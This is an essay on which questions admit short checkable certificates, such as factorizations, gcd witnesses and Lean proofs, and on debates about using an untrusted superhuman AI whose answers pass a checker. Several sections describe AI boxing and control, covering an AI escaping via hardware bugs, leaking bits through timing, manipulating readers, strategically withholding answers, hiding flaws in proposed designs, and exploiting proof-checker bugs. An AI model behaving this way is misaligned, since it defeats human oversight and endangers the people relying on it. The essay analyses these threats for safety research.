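# Which practically valuable questions admit short checkable certificates

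## Certificates, checkers and the questions they can settle

In computer science, a certificate is evidence that comes with an answer and lets someone confirm it with far less work than finding it would take. Certificates matter most when the source of the answer can't be trusted. Ordinary software has bugs, and an artificial intelligence that far outperforms people at some task may also be wrong or may be working towards something its users do not want. Users may have no way to tell by examining the system, but they can still use its answer if they can check the certificate. We don't yet know which questions have answers that can be checked this way, or how many of those questions anyone needs answered.

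The answerer is the powerful, untrusted system, which some authors call an oracle, a prover or a genie. Suppose someone asks it to factor 391. A person trying primes by hand would rule out 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 before reaching 17, but checking the reply "17 × 23" takes one multiplication. The difference in work is small here but grows quickly with the size of the factors. If they were primes of 300 digits each, trying divisors one by one would take more steps than any computer could ever perform, while the multiplication would still take a fraction of a second. The check works no matter where the factors came from, so the person checking doesn't need to trust the answerer.

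The checker is a simple, trusted procedure that accepts or rejects an answer, in this case by multiplying the proposed factors. It applies a specification, a precise statement of what counts as correct. Even for 391, the specification needs care. "Two whole numbers whose product is 391" allows 1 × 391, which is true but useless, so the specification must also require both numbers to be greater than 1. If the asker wants prime factors, the checker must also test that 17 and 23 are prime. A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, or does so only with negligible probability. A sound checker may still reject a correct answer if the evidence for it is garbled, which leaves the asker without an answer but does not mislead anyone.

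### Certifying algorithms

In 1991 LEDA, a library of ready-made algorithms, gained a program for deciding whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper with no two lines crossing. The program's method was well known to be correct. Two years later a researcher sent the library's developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a network that the program had classed as non-planar, together with a drawing of it without crossings. The developers took some days to find the programming error, and concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way its user can easily check. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) later developed this principle into a theory. A certifying algorithm produces, with each output, a certificate for that output.

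Their simplest numerical example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number g that divides two given numbers a and b. For 391 and 299 it is 23. Anyone can confirm that 23 divides both, since 391 = 17 × 23 and 299 = 13 × 23. That shows only that 23 is a common divisor, though, and 1 would pass the same test. A version of Euclid's ancient method supplies what is missing, two integers s and t (one of them may be negative) with

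g = sa + tb.

In this case s = −3 and t = 4, because −3 × 391 + 4 × 299 = −1173 + 1196 = 23. Any number that divides both a and b also divides sa and tb, so it divides their sum, which is g. A number that divides g cannot be larger than g, so g is the greatest common divisor.

The asker does not have to know how the answerer found s and t, or that such integers always exist, which is a separate theorem. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) sets out what the asker does rely on. Let x be the input, y the output and w the certificate. The checker tests some condition W(x, y, w); for the greatest common divisor, the condition is that g divides a and b and equals sa + tb. The asker then needs proof that the checking program tests W correctly and that, if x is a legitimate input, W implies that y is a correct output.

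McConnell and colleagues add that W should be easy to test and the implication easy to prove, and they show why both are needed. An answerer could submit a complete log of its computation as the certificate. A checker could confirm the log line by line, but the log proves the answer correct only if the answerer's program is correct, which was the original doubt. At the other extreme, W could be the condition "y is correct". The implication is then trivial, but testing W means solving the problem again.

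Simple checkers can still be wrong. LEDA has a program that pairs up directly linked points in a network so that as many as possible have a partner. The program takes 15 pages to describe, while its checker fits on one. When Alkassar and colleagues tried to prove the checker correct, they found that it never tests whether the proposed pairs are linked in the network. Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019) recall in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* that the developers had taken this for granted. The gap may never have mattered for accidental bugs, but someone trying to deceive the checker could have got a false answer accepted by submitting a list of invented links of the right length.

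### NP, coNP and search problems

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives "short" and "checkable" exact meanings. Let n be the length of the question in symbols. A quantity is polynomial in n if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. 2ⁿ is not polynomial, because it eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. A family of yes-or-no questions is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that a checker can test in polynomial time, and the checker accepts no certificate when the answer is "no". The family is in coNP if the same holds with "yes" and "no" swapped.

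Some families of questions have short certificates for both yes and no answers. For example, the answer to "Does 391 have a divisor between 2 and 20?" is yes, and 17 certifies it. If the upper limit is 16 instead, the answer is no, and the factorization 17 × 23 certifies it. Fast methods can confirm that both factors are prime, and every divisor of 391 above 1 is a product of some of these primes, so none is smaller than 17.

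Satisfiability is the question of whether some assignment of true or false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. An assignment that works certifies a "yes", and the checker just evaluates the formula. A "no" seems harder to certify. The obvious proof goes through all 2ⁿ assignments for n variables, which is infeasible for a few hundred variables. Complexity theorists have long conjectured that NP and coNP differ, which would mean that no proof system gives every unsatisfiable formula a short refutation (a checkable proof that no satisfying assignment exists). McConnell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a naive solver that guesses assignments at random until one works. It eventually stops with a checkable answer if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise runs forever.

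A search problem asks for the object itself instead of asking whether one exists. "Find a divisor of 391 between 2 and 20" is the search version of the question above, and its certificate, 17, is also its answer. This kind of certificate is called a witness, although McConnell and colleagues use that word for certificates in general. The two versions can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, a computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding any of its factors. When the answerer is untrusted, it is usually better to ask the search version, because a bare "yes" gives the checker nothing to check.

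NP is a loose guide to which answers can be checked in practice. Its definition allows a checking time of n¹⁰⁰, which is polynomial but too slow to be useful. It also assumes that the answerer supplies one fixed text. In an interactive proof, the checker can ask the answerer random questions, and so confirm some answers for which nobody has a short certificate. The definition of NP also doesn't specify how hard the certificate is to find.

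### What a proof checker leaves to trust

A mathematical proof is also a certificate if its author writes it so that a machine can check each step. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. The automation that helps its users write proofs doesn't need to be correct, because a small program called the kernel checks every finished proof against the rules of the logic. *Type Checking in Lean 4* gives this as the reason for keeping the kernel small and separate.

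The largest test so far came on November 20, 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Nobody had read the whole proof, but the communities had to examine only the statement, the axioms and the checking software.

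A formal statement specifies what a proof must establish, and no software can tell whether it is the intended statement, as *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference explicitly notes. For the Riemann hypothesis, the risk of a wrong statement was small. The formal statement takes one line on top of existing definitions: every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described such a statement more than a year before there was a proof it could have been tailored to. Two independent programs then confirmed that the theorem proved in Alpöge's files is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.

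In other cases, the Lean code leaves out a paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, the code for about 38 of 290 results does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would have wrongly assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem.

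Axioms are statements that a proof may assume. Lean has three standard axioms, and a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The list matters because authors can declare new axioms, and because Lean treats an unfinished step, marked "sorry", as another axiom. The Riemann proof uses only the three standard axioms.

That leaves the kernel, which can itself have flaws. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), let a malicious program get any statement accepted as proved. The usual defence is to run several independently written checkers, on the assumption that they will not share a bug. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this flaw, but it had a different one, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel flaw, showed that a single false proof could exploit both. The Lean Language Reference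 also records another false proof that Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted because they contained the same mistake.

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, attributes the run of discoveries to AI models that had become very good at finding bugs, and reports no case of an AI agent exploiting one without being asked to. The Lean manual still counts unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious. Breitner's remedy was con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof, relative to ordinary set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Users must still trust set theory, the computer, and a few tools for exporting the proof and comparing statements, but this is much less than trusting whoever or whatever wrote 17 million lines.

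The same proof fills 61.6 gigabytes in the form that checkers take as input, more than a person could read in a lifetime. It is still a short certificate, because what counts is how much computation it takes to check. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes on a machine running 80 threads, and con-leche in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64.

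Förster, Klesen and colleagues (2024) study drawings meant to convince a sceptical person of one fact about a network. For instance, a drawing might show that a single switch joins the network's two halves, so that a manager with no technical background will pay for a second switch. Such a drawing also shows why the claim is true, whereas a certificate only has to establish that it is.

### Four tests for a question

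Four tests decide whether a certified answer to a question is available and worth having.

1. Can anyone state precisely what a correct answer is? For a factor of 391 this takes one line. For "a good design for this bridge" someone must first write down loads, materials and a budget, and the answerer will be held to what they wrote, including whatever they forgot.

2. Does a short certificate exist? McConnell and colleagues prove that, in a sense, one nearly always does: a program that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness can submit its text, that proof and a record of its run. But following the record costs about as much as computing the answer afresh, so this is no help to an asker with a weak computer. And for next year's wheat price no evidence available today proves any figure.

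3. Can the answerer find it? Knowing an answer and being able to certify it can come apart. When McConnell and colleagues wrote, fast programs could decide whether a network would stay connected after losing any two of its points, in time proportional to the network's size. The best certifying method they knew took time proportional to the square of the number of points.

4. Does the certified statement settle the practical matter? Suppose a clerk asks whether customer number 12 is in a sorted list. Two neighbouring entries, 10 and 15, certify that it is not, and the checker has to look at nothing else. If the list was never properly sorted, the same certificate passes and customer 12 may be further down. The clerk also needs the list to be up to date, and no checker that sees only the list can test that.

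## The view that certifiable questions are worth a great deal

Optimists about certificates think people could check the answers to many of the questions they would most want to ask a superhuman system. Several of them reached this view through AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. They argue that if nobody solves that problem in time, people could still use an unaligned system, provided it only answers questions whose answers a checker can test.

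### A theorem prover and a universal solver

Yair Halberstadt's *Super intelligent AIs that don’t require alignment* starts from two dangers. An AI system might break out of its computer, for instance by exploiting a hardware bug, or it might give answers that lead people into harm. Halberstadt treats escape as a computer security problem, which is extremely hard but familiar. Nobody knows how to make a system give only the answers people want, but it can only do harm through its answers if it has several to choose from. Halberstadt therefore proposes asking only questions that have a single right answer and for which a lie could be detected.

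The first design is a theorem prover whose proofs nobody sees. The answerer receives a mathematical statement and some axioms, and submits a proof, a disproof or nothing. A checker tests the submission and releases only one of three messages: "proved", "disproved" or "gave up". If the axioms are consistent, no statement has both a proof and a disproof, so the answerer can only choose between the right answer and giving up. Halberstadt would limit that choice by shutting the system down if it gives up more than 1% of the time.

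The 1% rule would be hard to follow. OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October 2026, but its system had solved under 10% of the problems it tried, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (2026). A system with that record would break the rule almost at once, however honest it was. The rule only suits questions that the asker already knows the system can solve.

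Halberstadt also objects that the design yields at most one bit of information per run. A 300-digit prime factor holds about 1,000 bits, so extracting one through yes-or-no questions would take about 1,000 runs of a superhuman system. Halberstadt expects that less careful developers would build something dangerous long before this became practical.

The second design releases the solution itself. It handles problems in FNP, the search version of NP. One run can return a whole route, or a computer program with a proof that it works. But most of these questions have many right answers, so the answerer could pick the one that suits its own ends. Halberstadt's partial remedy is to disguise each question so that the answerer can't tell what effect its answer will have.

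One solver would be enough, because FNP has complete problems. A problem is complete if a fast program can translate every other problem in the class into it and translate the solutions back. Satisfiability is the standard example. Any checker is a computation, so for questions of a given length an engineer could build it as a circuit of simple logic gates. Give each wire a variable that is true when the wire carries a 1. A gate whose output c is on exactly when a and b are both on then becomes three conditions:

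- a or not c
- b or not c
- c or not a or not b

Joining such conditions for every gate with one requiring the last wire to signal "accept" gives a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some certificate passes the check. Any satisfying assignment contains such a certificate.

For example, one can factor 391 by writing a Boolean formula for a circuit that multiplies two five-bit numbers and fixing the output at 391. Five-bit numbers go no higher than 31, which rules out 1 × 391. Any assignment that satisfies the formula must therefore set the ten input variables to 10001 and 10111 (17 and 23 in binary), in either order. The same method works for timetables, chip layouts and formal proofs up to a chosen length.

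Halberstadt uses a different example, which is to find a one-to-one matching between the points of two networks such that two points are linked in the first exactly when their partners are linked in the second. Halberstadt calls this problem complete, but it is graph isomorphism, which *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (2026) lists among the problems that nobody has shown to be complete. There is good reason to doubt that it is. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026), in *Deterministic n^O(log n) Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, solve it in a number of steps equal to n raised to a power that grows only as fast as the logarithm of n. That is barely more than polynomial, and if the problem were complete, every other problem in NP would be almost as easy. The mistake is easy to fix by using satisfiability instead, or graph homomorphism, which is the name Halberstadt gives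 the problem. Graph homomorphism is a separate problem that is complete. Its mapping only has to carry linked points to linked points, and may send several points to the same one.

A complete problem is also as hard as anything in its class. Most experts believe that P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, is smaller than NP, in which case no practical system could solve every case. Halberstadt replies that this limits every kind of AI equally. Any AI does well on tractable questions, and translating them leaves them tractable. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that existing tools often solve practical cases of satisfiability and route planning. But translation may have a drawback that Halberstadt leaves out. A system trained on mathematicians' writing would get little help from that training if it were given a conjecture as a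 formula with billions of variables. A practical system would probably take each question in its natural form and use a checker designed for that form.

### What people would ask for

A practical algorithm showing that P = NP would be a universal solver, and complexity theorists have long imagined what one would be worth. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls a joke from 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems. The joke was that anyone who proved P = NP would collect $7 million, by using the result to solve the other six. P versus NP remains open, but Fortnow now finds it hard to name a real-world task, other than breaking codes, that still needs P = NP.

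Simon Fischer's *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* sets a higher standard than usefulness. A pivotal act is one that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI, for example by destroying all the world's graphics processors. Fischer would let the system release only information that the question already determines, and would use interactive proofs to go beyond NP. Fischer then rates four kinds of use:

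| Use | Feasible? | Enough for a pivotal act? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proving theorems, designing hardware and software to specification, finding software flaws, breaking codes | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| Designing nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines) | Unclear | Clearly |
| Finding better components for AI systems | Probably | No |
| Finding AI systems that people can understand | Unclear | Maybe |

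The uses that Fischer is confident about would not be pivotal, though Fischer expects the first group to bring its owners a lot of money and power. The case for nanotechnology is that physics and chemistry follow mathematical laws, so someone might specify a device and its manufacture mathematically and ask for a design to match. Fischer claims no expertise on how hard that would be. A certificate would show only that the design works according to the equations, and the equations would also have to describe the real materials well enough. To ask for AI systems that people can understand, someone must first define which programs count as understandable. Fischer sees the lack of mathematical definitions for the questions that matter most as the main obstacle to the whole plan.

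Logan Zoellner's *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* has 20 entries, including an encryption scheme that resists quantum computers, the best design for an AI chip, a stock-trading algorithm, a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest", and a proof or disproof of the existence of God. Zoellner assumes an oracle that accepts a problem stated about as carefully as a Mathematical Olympiad question, turns it into a formal specification, proves the result and summarizes the proof for people.

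Commenters objected that the argument depends mostly on this assumption. One wrote that many entries are not easily specified statements of formal logic, and another doubted that anything short of a strongly superhuman general intelligence could formalize some of them. The Collatz conjecture, also on the list, can be stated in one line: if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Nobody has a comparably precise definition of "harmless". The trading algorithm is easy to specify, since Zoellner asks for the one that does best on past data, but an investor wants to know how it will do next year.

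Zoellner answered that the list was only meant to refute the claim that theorem provers would not help at all. Zoellner thought "only like 2-3" entries would be practical with systems built before the singularity, the point at which AI progress runs away from human control, and guessed that a superintelligent prover would bring most of the others within reach. But a more powerful prover would still need a definition of "harmless", and if it wrote that definition itself, no checker could confirm that the definition matched what people meant.

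### Proofs from a hostile source

All these plans have a checker read something written by a possibly hostile system. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that this is safe because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement. A proof can be checked without considering who wrote it or why, just as the factors of 391 can be checked by multiplying them. Their example is a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, whose running time is proportional to the length of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write programs and the proofs that those programs meet their specifications, but they would never let it write the checker. People would stay in charge of the specifications, with help from AI.

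The argument depends on the checker being sound, and even Lean's kernel has had flaws. It also covers only whether an answer is correct, not what else the answer might do. Halberstadt imagines asking for a program that sorts a list and getting one that has a valid proof that it sorts the list but also starts a nuclear war.

Tegmark and Omohundro admit that nobody can yet formally specify "don't drive humanity extinct". They point to easier targets that would still be valuable, such as securing computers, cryptocurrencies, private messages and critical infrastructure. For instance, they think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A proof that a computer meets this specification would be worth having, but it would not keep out a thief with a stolen password.

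Tegmark and Omohundro also make a stronger claim, that proof is the only route to AI that people can be sure of controlling. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every statement that is true in all models of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AI may well find that way. But the theorem doesn't limit the length of proofs, so a computer might be safe even though every proof of its safety is too long for any machine to write down.

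### Why certified answers may be cheap

Where a short certificate exists, the answerer still has to find it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives a general reason to expect that it will. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring ones. A checker can supply the scores. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. In the ideal case:

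- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- each check takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the score closely tracks quality
- the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them

Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1 meets all five conditions. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions, has worked on this problem.

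As evidence, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also observes that hard-to-verify benchmarks rarely become popular, so there are few to compare with. Wei's idea of verification is also looser than a certificate. Wei counts a site like Instagram as easy to verify because any user can see whether it works, but users would not notice a backdoor. Training against a check makes a system good at passing it, which means giving correct answers if the checker is sound, but a system can pass a casual inspection without being correct.

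Jacob Hilton's *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* applies similar reasoning to the next several years. Hilton thinks there could be a period in the late 2020s and early 2030s when AI is vastly better than people at mathematics but still worse at most office jobs. "Vastly better" means that, within a couple of hours, it could formally prove or disprove anything a human mathematician could have settled in about ten years. Hilton's main reason is that mathematics offers cheap, automatic feedback. Board games and video games offer it too, and superhuman AI took relatively little research effort there. The feedback from running a small business, by contrast, is slow, expensive and open to interpretation.

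Recent results in mathematics support Hilton's view. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results, each with a Lean certificate, on ten problems where there had been no progress on the main question for at least a decade. At the list prices of an existing OpenAI model, finding all ten results would have cost roughly $2,000, or $200 each. That excludes the cost of writing the proofs in Lean afterwards and of failed attempts on other problems, but even ten times as much would be very little for results of this kind.

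Hilton is less sure that this would change much outside the formal sciences. The largest effects might be in cryptography, software verification and programming languages, because most experimental sciences are not held back by a shortage of theorems. One commenter replied that cheap proofs could create new uses. A business that now spends six months and $50,000 on each prototype might instead go through dozens a day on paper for $1,000. The commenter couldn't name an industry where this would work. Another suggested protein design, but there the computer's output is a prediction that a laboratory still has to test.

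### Premises that need evidence

The optimists' best-supported premise is that AI can find short certificates where they exist, although nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics. It is less clear whether short certificates exist for some of the uses they list, such as Zoellner's example of the best AI chip. A simulation can confirm how fast a proposed design runs, but showing that the design is the best also requires a proof that no faster one exists.

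The plans also need people to be able to write specifications at a reasonable cost. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* is a collection of unsolved mathematical problems, each with a program that checks proposed solutions. Epoch AI describes both as labor-intensive to produce, even though mathematical definitions are already precise, and its main cost is paying mathematicians. Halberstadt hopes the answerer could help if someone devised a measure of how closely a formal specification matches an English description, then asked for a specification that scores well. The measure would need the same scrutiny as any other specification, because the answerer could return a text that scores well but means something else.

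Another premise is that the answerer will cooperate. A system that can't get a false answer past the checker can still withhold true ones, and it could steer people towards its own plan by choosing which ones to withhold. Fischer calls this a potentially fatal obstacle and proposes running several different AIs or fixing the order of questions in advance.

The least supported premise is that certified answers would be valuable enough to matter. Fischer and Zoellner list things they can imagine asking for, but neither estimates how much of the work people now pay experts to do could be certified. A commenter asked Hilton what anyone would do with such a mathematician if it were available today at $1 a question. Certified proofs are now cheap enough that the proofs people pay for would be better evidence of their value than any list.

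## The view that certified answers are safe but of little use

Some people accept that certified answers could be safe but doubt they would be very useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* makes this case in a dialogue, part of which is still in note form. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, because that sounds safer than one that acts in the world. Bob asks how much safer it would be and what she would use it for.

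If its makers get its goals wrong, Bob points out, the system may want to do something other than answer questions. Bob also weighs the gain in safety against the loss in usefulness. An AI that builds its own molecular machines might be able to stop other people's dangerous AI. One that only answers questions probably couldn't, unless someone asked it how to build the first kind, and then it would be no safer. Alice responds with a series of restrictions:

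| Alice's proposal | Bob's objection |
| --- | --- |
| Seal the computer in a chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for its answers | The currents in its circuits might affect the radio signal |
| Run it inside three layers of simulation and tell it nothing about its hardware | It can manipulate the people who read its answers |
| Tell it nothing about people | It can work out a lot from its own code |
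| Let it send only a few bits | It can send more through the timing of its reply |
| Control the timing | What could anyone do with a few bits? |
| Ask which of two policies would better protect the world from AI | It can pick the one that helps a future hostile AI |
| Have it prove theorems that people chose beforehand, and let a checker release only a 0 or a 1 | This might work, but it is useless |

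The theorems in the last design are statements in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the usual axioms for mathematics. Thermite destroys the checker after it outputs its verdict.

The last two designs can both release as little as one bit, but Bob accepts only the one with a checker, because a sound checker never reports a proof that doesn't exist. He rejects the other as unsafe because nothing stops the system from naming the worse policy.

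### Why Bob calls it useless

Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. Alice answers that the system could take mathematics further than people would in 200 years. Bob makes three claims in his replies, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

One argument for this view is that the theorems people can name are rarely the ones that matter. Bob speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's AI safety organisation. He says that if MIRI had always had Alice's box, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own would be ahead by "maybe a week or a month". Alpöge's proof has since settled the Riemann hypothesis, and knowing that it is true does not make AI less dangerous, much as Bob expected. But MIRI is one small organisation in a field with few agreed definitions,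 so its experience is weak evidence about fields such as cryptography, where people have known for decades what they would like to prove.

Bob also claims that most of the work is thinking of the theorem. MIRI has rarely known exactly what it wanted to prove, and then only for perhaps a week at a time. This could be a problem even if the right theorem would be extremely valuable. If a team spends nine-tenths of its time on definitions and conjectures, instant proofs save it only the remaining tenth.

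Suppose someone wants a theorem that a certain program always chooses good actions. This is easy to prove if the program is given a list of every possible action and how good its results would be, because it can just pick the best one. Writing the list is hard, because it requires knowing how the world works, what each action would lead to, and how to value the outcome. Anyone who could put all that into mathematics would already have done most of the work of making a safe AI.

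But Bob doesn't consider that instant proofs would also help with definitions. Mathematicians often discover that a definition is wrong when something absurd follows from it, and with a fast prover they would find out sooner. This could save the team much more than a tenth of its time.

Alice then asks whether the system could suggest theorems itself, for instance about a design for an AI that can safely build its own successors. Bob's third claim is that this would make the system dangerous again, because it could influence what people build. It might propose a design with a true theorem about it and a hidden flaw in how the new AI makes decisions, such as a weakness to blackmail. The checker would confirm the theorem, and people might build the AI. This is a serious objection to letting the system design AI, since nobody has a full list of the properties to demand. The objection matters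 much less if the system only suggests intermediate steps towards a theorem that people chose, and only the checker reads them, because a bad suggestion would then just waste time.

The box may also be less narrow than Bob assumes, so his complaint about mathematics doesn't automatically apply to engineering. A commenter on Arbital, a website that carries the dialogue, points out that the box is equivalent to a good satisfiability solver, so it could also work on timetables and chip layouts. The asker can even build a whole solution from single bits by finding out whether there is a solution that starts with 1, fixing the first digit accordingly, and moving on to the next. This only works if the system always does its best, because otherwise the asker can't tell a refusal from a "no".

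### Outputs that are both decisive and checkable

Yudkowsky makes a more general claim in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect superhuman AI to kill everyone: there is "no pivotal output of an AGI [artificial general intelligence] that is humanly checkable" and usable "to safely save the world but only after checking it". "Pivotal" means the same as in Fischer's pivotal acts, which stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is also very safe, but building one doesn't stop a rival laboratory from finishing its own AI six months later.

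People can't carry out a pivotal act today, the argument goes, so an AI that could would have to know something they don't, at least that a certain series of actions leads to the result they want. People would then lack the knowledge to work out everything else those actions would do. Elsewhere in the list, Yudkowsky imagines showing the correct design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century. That person still wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they have never heard of.

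People can sometimes check answers they could not have found themselves, as they did with Alpöge's proof. A pivotal act is harder to check because nobody can specify it. Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying all the world's graphics processors, which would require machines that operate in the open air in every region. To certify that a plan for this is safe, someone would have to write down every kind of harm the plan must avoid and a reliable model of the world to test it against.

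The claim therefore depends on whether any pivotal act is simple enough to specify. Yudkowsky observes that nobody has named a use of AI that is weak enough to be safe and still pivotal, and he sees no reason why one should exist. This is a good reason to doubt that such a use exists, but it doesn't prove that none does.

### Is checking easier than finding?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls Yudkowsky's view of checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks checking is much easier than producing in virtually every domain of practical research and development. When asked for examples, his answers included recognizing a good computer science paper, testing a quantum computer and evaluating a theory in physics. Most of these involve no certificate. People who recognize a good paper rely on their own judgment,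 and usually on the author's honesty.

One reply cited Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. Kempe made an honest mistake, and someone trying to deceive readers could have hidden a flaw more carefully. The case is a good reason not to rely on expert readers, but it isn't an argument against formal certificates, because Kempe wrote his proof for human readers. It could not have passed a proof checker like Lean, since the faulty step has no valid derivation.

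John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has argued that checking is not generally easier than producing. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. A general checker has to cope with every possible input, including those designed to fool it. Wentworth suspects that people think checking is easy because they have in mind problems in NP, where it is easy by definition.

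Christiano replied that users don't have to accept whatever they are given. A customer who asks for a pile of sand over six inches tall, and gets one that is over by a ten-millionth of an inch, can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who wants a program that stops can reject any program that won't obviously stop. Requiring a certificate makes this a fixed rule, since the checker rejects every program without a valid proof that it stops.

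Wentworth answered that an adversary would look for something that seems fine to the person checking it. Sending work back only helps people who realize they are unsure, and a human reviewer can be confident and wrong. A sound checker avoids this problem because it rejects whatever it can't confirm.

Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about how much a reviewer has to catch. Wentworth said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if making an error meant a death sentence, and that delegating work to AI only requires a meaningful chance of catching a cheat. That chance is probably enough to deter a contractor who wants more work, but it is less reassuring with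 a system that needs to cheat successfully only once.

Christiano added that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. If Alice says a program is insecure, she can prove it by breaking in. But, as a commenter objected, fixing one flaw after another never shows that none are left.

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) extends the argument to everyday shopping. Wentworth thinks most things in an ordinary house have some flaw that the owner would gladly have paid to avoid but didn't know to look for. A commenter called this beside the point, because noticing a refrigerator's flaws could still be easier than designing a better one. Both may be right, since checking can be much easier than producing and still not be reliable enough.

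A certificate wouldn't help the shopper either. Certifying that a refrigerator is the best for a particular shopper would require a formula that is satisfiable exactly when that claim is true. Wentworth has no idea how to write one, even with a perfect simulation of the shopper, because people's long-term values differ from both what they say they want and what they choose. If an AI supplied a proof, the shopper couldn't tell whether its assumptions about those values were right.

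### Two standards of usefulness

Yudkowsky and the optimists often mean different things by "useful". In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an answer is useful only if it could help save the world from AI, so Bob dismisses mathematical progress as one more contribution to a big pool. By ordinary standards, an answer is useful if it saves lives or people would pay a lot for it. Bob admits that the box would move whole fields of mathematics forward by decades, which would be a triumph by ordinary standards. Wei uses the ordinary standard when noting that solving a single open problem can be extremely valuable, even if the method works on nothing else. A certified program that prevented billions of dollars of theft would easily meet this standard too, though Bob would still call it useless.

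Some people who share Yudkowsky's worries about AI also reject the stricter standard. Christiano thinks no single act has to be pivotal. AI that does what people want could gradually reduce the danger, for example by speeding up alignment research or by convincing people that the risk is real. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* recommends many acts by many people and institutions, which takes more coordination but may involve less extreme risks. If these views are right, the world becomes safer through many contributions, and certified answers could be among them.

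### What would count against this view

Yudkowsky has described what would refute the strict version. In a conversation in September 2021, Richard Ngo asked him about AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that if an AI could save the world just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, building it would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research. As an example, he imagined aliens who promise a safe superintelligence to anyone who gives them a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a well-known statement about whole numbers. He thought that an AI with no deep understanding of mathematics might manage such a proof.

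AI has since proved an even more famous conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, so the missing part is a real theorem whose proof would make as much difference as the one in Yudkowsky's example. Nobody has named one, but few people seem to have looked, so this is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be after a long search.

It is easier to test whether certified answers have much everyday value. If the view is right, proofs will change little outside mathematics now that they are easy to get. The view would be wrong if software became much more secure, or engineering much faster, wherever people could state what they wanted proved. Bob's claim about formulation would also look doubtful if research teams with instant proofs began to settle on good definitions much sooner.

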